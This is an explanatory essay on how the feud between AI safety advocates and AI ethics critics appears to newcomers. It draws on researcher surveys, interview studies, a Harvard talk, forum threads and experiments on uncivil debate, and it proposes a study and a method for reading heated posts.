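In a 2024 survey, few AI researchers named extinction or bias as their main worry about AI, though a student who learned about the field from Twitter might expect most of them to worry about one or the other. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed nearly 100,000 people who had written AI papers in June and July 2024 and received 4,260 usable responses, which they report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). When the survey asked what single thing about AI worried them most, 3.4% of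 answers mentioned existential risk, 4.5% mentioned bias and 5.1% mentioned hype. The most common worry, at 10.6%, was malicious use of AI.

Critics could fairly quote the 3.4% against anyone who says most researchers are preoccupied with extinction. But O'Donovan and colleagues separately counted another 4.0% of answers about alignment and control, and the question missed anyone for whom extinction came second. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI seemed more alarming because it asked for a probability. The median answer to one version of its question about extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was 5%. Margaret Mitchell complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that this survey had left out the main AI ethics conferences, and she suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Fewer than 8% of the people O'Donovan's team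 emailed completed its survey, so its respondents may not be typical either.

Researchers' worries also varied with what they expected AI to become. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable. In that group, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2% named hype. Among those who disagreed, 1% named existential risk or alignment and 10% named hype. The difference matches the two sides of the public argument, but about nine in ten people in each group named something else.

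### Does learning about AI safety make people worry?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with a background in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field asked them how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and whether they agreed with nine statements, most of them about risk. He had emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Although 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% knew instrumental convergence, the power-seeking tendency that Bostrom described, well or fairly well.

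Respondents who knew ideas from AI safety research tended to worry more. One such idea is scalable oversight, which means ways for people to keep checking AI systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents who knew it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. This explanation would be convenient for safety advocates, since it implies that they mostly need to explain themselves better.

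The link is weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 means no relationship. Knowledge of the idea accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that learning the arguments makes people worry. People who already worry have more reason to read about AI safety. A student whose friends run an AI safety group may pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from them. Some sceptics may have heard the basic argument, found it silly and stopped reading before they learned the technical terms.

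The mix of people in the survey could also produce the link between knowledge and worry. About 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, who know the terms because of their job and probably chose the job because they were worried. They averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics. Suppose they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence 2.5 points higher than everyone else did. By a rough calculation, that alone would give a correlation of about −0.2, even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among the other respondents.

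Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better way to test cause and effect. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a Wired article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. Field didn't ask about ideas from AI ethics, so we can't tell whether safety researchers know as little about the critics' field.

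Conversations may affect newcomers' views more than short readings do. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and presented some arguments for risk from AI. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, and *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that they were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments than the rest. Five or six months later, about half of the researchers said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. The interviews may have affected people new to the subject more, but Gates found this hard to tell. There was no comparison group, and people may overstate an interview's effect if they liked the interviewer. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates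 writes that coming across as friendly probably helped.

### Newcomers at Harvard

The clearest sign that newcomers are easier to sway comes from a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 audience members before and after the talk. Soares argued for extinction risk for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

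Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which had no control group. The audience was also unusual because its median estimate was already around 50% before the talk. At that point, familiarity with the subject had no clear connection with people's estimates. Afterwards, the people who knew more gave lower estimates, which is the opposite of Field's pattern, so familiarity evidently doesn't move everyone's estimates in the same direction. A talk by Bender might have moved the same 15 people's estimates just as far the other way.

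Two years earlier, *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that about 40% of 273 undergraduates agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction. Students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree, but the class may have worried them, or students who were already worried may have chosen to take it. Two of the survey's four authors belonged to an AI safety student group. When students described their biggest concerns in their own words, job losses were the most common, with 44 answers, about a third of the total. Nine answers were about extinction and three about bias.

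### What people asked on forums

In three threads on forums popular with effective altruists and rationalists, people trying to make sense of the quarrel describe how it looked to them. Only a few people chose to write, and the forums mostly attract people who encountered the safety side's arguments first.

In one discussion, a student had concluded that the "responsible/fair" AI community, with Gebru as the example, didn't get along with the "beneficial/safe" one, and asked how their ideas differed and whom else to read. One person answered that the divide was mostly social and listed more than a dozen researchers in AI ethics. Another pointed out that both groups study cause and effect with similar tools, and thought much of the animosity came from their different politics. A third person called the fairness side "political to the hilt" and the safety side non-political, but later withdrew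 the answer. When a commenter said that safety researchers were neutral or positive about AI ethics, someone replied that these researchers usually seemed to think fairness research was "somewhere between useless and negligibly positive".

The student found the answers excellent. There weren't enough jobs in AI safety, so the student expected many people who wanted one, themselves included, to end up in AI ethics research groups instead. Understanding the other side was a way to prepare for working there.

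In another thread, someone offered a bounty to AI ethicists who would set out their substantive arguments. This person evidently knew about the conflict but hadn't found the reasoning behind it. A forum member replied that the critics' views were well documented and in many ways close to those of safety advocates, except that the critics saw the market as the dangerous force rather than the machine. The member pasted an AI-written summary of an interview with Gebru and Bender, joking that the two would be disappointed. The summary had 64 points and stated at least four times that language models only seem intelligent. The member wasn't an AI ethicist, so the person offering the bounty didn't pay it, but offered to give $50 to charity instead.

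The third thread's writer had noticed growing hostility from what they called the "AI 4 social justice" community, but thought its members should be natural allies. The writer believed Google had treated Gebru and Mitchell unfairly, which showed the danger of a few firms having so much power, and asked how the two groups could work together. One person replied that they doubted a productive disagreement with Gebru was possible, since she seemed to have made up her mind, and suggested writing for other readers instead.

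### Four ways the quarrel might affect a newcomer

The side a newcomer meets first may determine which questions seem important. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, announced a talk by Gates with five general readings, including Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, and a Vox article on AI as a threat to humanity. Another, Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, also covers bias, but none was by the critics in this quarrel. A student who began with that list would probably ask how dangerous AI could become, whereas one who began with "Gender Shades" would ask whom today's products fail. The Harvard talk suggests that a first encounter can change people's views, at least for that evening, but nobody seems to have tested whether the change lasts after they hear the other side.

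A supervisor can influence a student more than any reading list, though students sometimes resist. In *Studying People to Study AI*, one doctoral student described an adviser who just wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI. The student planned to "shoehorn in" the social questions they considered important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

Labels may also replace arguments. A beginner can pick up in a minute the idea that "doomers" are cranks or that Gebru is "woke", but needs much longer to learn what either side thinks. Experienced people get confused too. Some of the researchers Gates interviewed took alignment research to mean ethics. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one researcher named the idea that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in the movies. Such confusion makes it easier for labels to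 take hold, but it doesn't show that labels caused it, because people misunderstood AI safety before the quarrel became heated.

Hostile posts could put newcomers off the field. In *Keep Calm in Heated Debates*, Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues had 222 prospective teachers read a newspaper article about two scientific experts who disagreed. Those who read a civil version thought the experts were more knowledgeable, honest and well-meaning than those who read a rude one. But the tone didn't affect how useful they thought the findings might be in the classroom. In *Conflicting evidence or conflicting opinions?* (2017), Mayweg-Paus and Jucks had 150 students read a discussion between experts about children's use of computers. The students judged the experts more favourably when each gave arguments on both sides.

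These experiments suggest that when Gebru mocks Yudkowsky, a stranger may trust her less without thinking better of his argument. They don't show that the stranger would avoid both fields. The participants also had no stake in the disputes they read about, and someone hurt by a biased system might instead find Gebru's anger reassuring.

People may also join the side whose members resemble them. In O'Donovan's survey, 8% of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of men, possibly because people notice the harms most likely to affect them. One woman in *Studying People to Study AI* felt pressure in the other direction. She worked in a theoretical research group and avoided studies with human participants because she feared her colleagues would think she was doing "'woman' research".

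Roytburg and Miller found that researchers mostly write papers with people from their own field, but that doesn't show what drew them to it. Money could be another reason. A researcher quoted in *Studying People to Study AI* said that even at a conference meant for both fields, "the safety groups have money and presence". A student who needs an income might join a safety group without resembling its members.

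### What newcomers gain from sharp criticism

Recruiters have little reason to mention the problems with their own field. A student who hears about AI safety only from people offering fellowships may not learn that much of the field's money comes from a few donors, or that some advocates take jobs at the companies building the systems they fear. Critics often bring up both facts. Safety advocates can tell a student of AI ethics that a system may be dangerous even if it understands nothing, which a beginner might not gather from critics' jokes comparing language models to parrots.

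The quarrel can also lead people to better reading. The student on the forum asked about AI ethics because the two communities didn't get along, and got a list of researchers and the names of the main conferences. The writer who wanted an alliance had drawn a lesson about corporate power from how Google treated Gebru. Both might have learned less if the two sides had kept quiet about their disagreements, though they could have learned just as much from a polite argument.

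### An experiment that would measure the effect

Researchers could test the effect of hostility by randomly assigning students to read civil or hostile versions of the same criticism. They could recruit 1,250 computer science students who had never worked in either field and divide them into five groups of 250. Two groups would read a critic's objections to AI safety, one in a civil version and the other in a hostile one. Two more would read civil and hostile versions of a safety advocate's objections to the critics. The last would read a neutral description of both fields. With groups of this size, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference of a quarter of a standard deviation.

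The civil and hostile versions would have to make the same claims with the same evidence. The civil one might say, "The letter gives no evidence that these models are close to human intelligence." The hostile one would say, "These clowns give no evidence that their precious models are close to human intelligence." Without the neutral text, nobody could separate the effect of rudeness from the effect of criticism. In *When the public disagrees*, a study of trust in scientists online, Nowak and Krämer similarly compared neutral comments with factual criticism and emotional criticism.

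Afterwards the students would explain each side's argument in their own words, and people from that side would mark the explanations without knowing which text the student had read. The students would also rate how much they trusted each side. To measure career interest, the researchers could offer places in reading groups on both subjects and count the sign-ups, then ask six months later what the students were working on.

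If hostility puts newcomers off, the hostile texts should reduce sign-ups for both reading groups. If it makes people take sides, sign-ups should rise for one group and fall for the other. Another experiment could give everyone both sides' arguments in random order, to see whether people favor the side they read first. Neither experiment could reproduce the effect of years of reading angry posts, but both would be much better than guessing from forum threads.

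### How to read a heated thread

A beginner can get something useful from an angry post by rewriting it without the insults and sorting what is left into three kinds of claim:

- For a claim of fact, ask what record or test would show that it was false.
- For a claim of priority, ask what the writer is comparing, and what someone would have to believe to rank the two things the other way.
- For a claim of motive, cross it out and see whether the rest of the argument still stands.

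The forum post about allies quotes a tweet by Gebru that contains all three. She said that effective altruists in Silicon Valley were convincing themselves that the way they were "exploiting people and causing harm" was "the best possible thing they can be doing in the world". It helps to find the original of a quoted tweet before judging it, because people tend to quote the angriest part.

The factual claim is that these people exploit others and cause harm. To judge it, a beginner needs to know who did what to whom. Effective altruists' money helped start leading AI companies, and pay records or interviews with data workers could show whether those companies exploited anyone. If they did, their donors would bear some responsibility, but an effective altruist who only buys malaria nets would not.

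The claim about priorities is that newcomers to AI safety could be doing something more valuable. Whether that's true depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, how much their work reduces the danger, and how much weight present harms should get. Proof of exploitation would count heavily against the work, but wouldn't settle those questions.

"Convincing themselves" is a claim about motive, because it implies self-deception. The other two claims don't depend on it, so a beginner can leave it until last. The reply that Gebru seemed to have made up her mind can also wait. It may be true, but it isn't evidence of whether anyone exploited the data workers.
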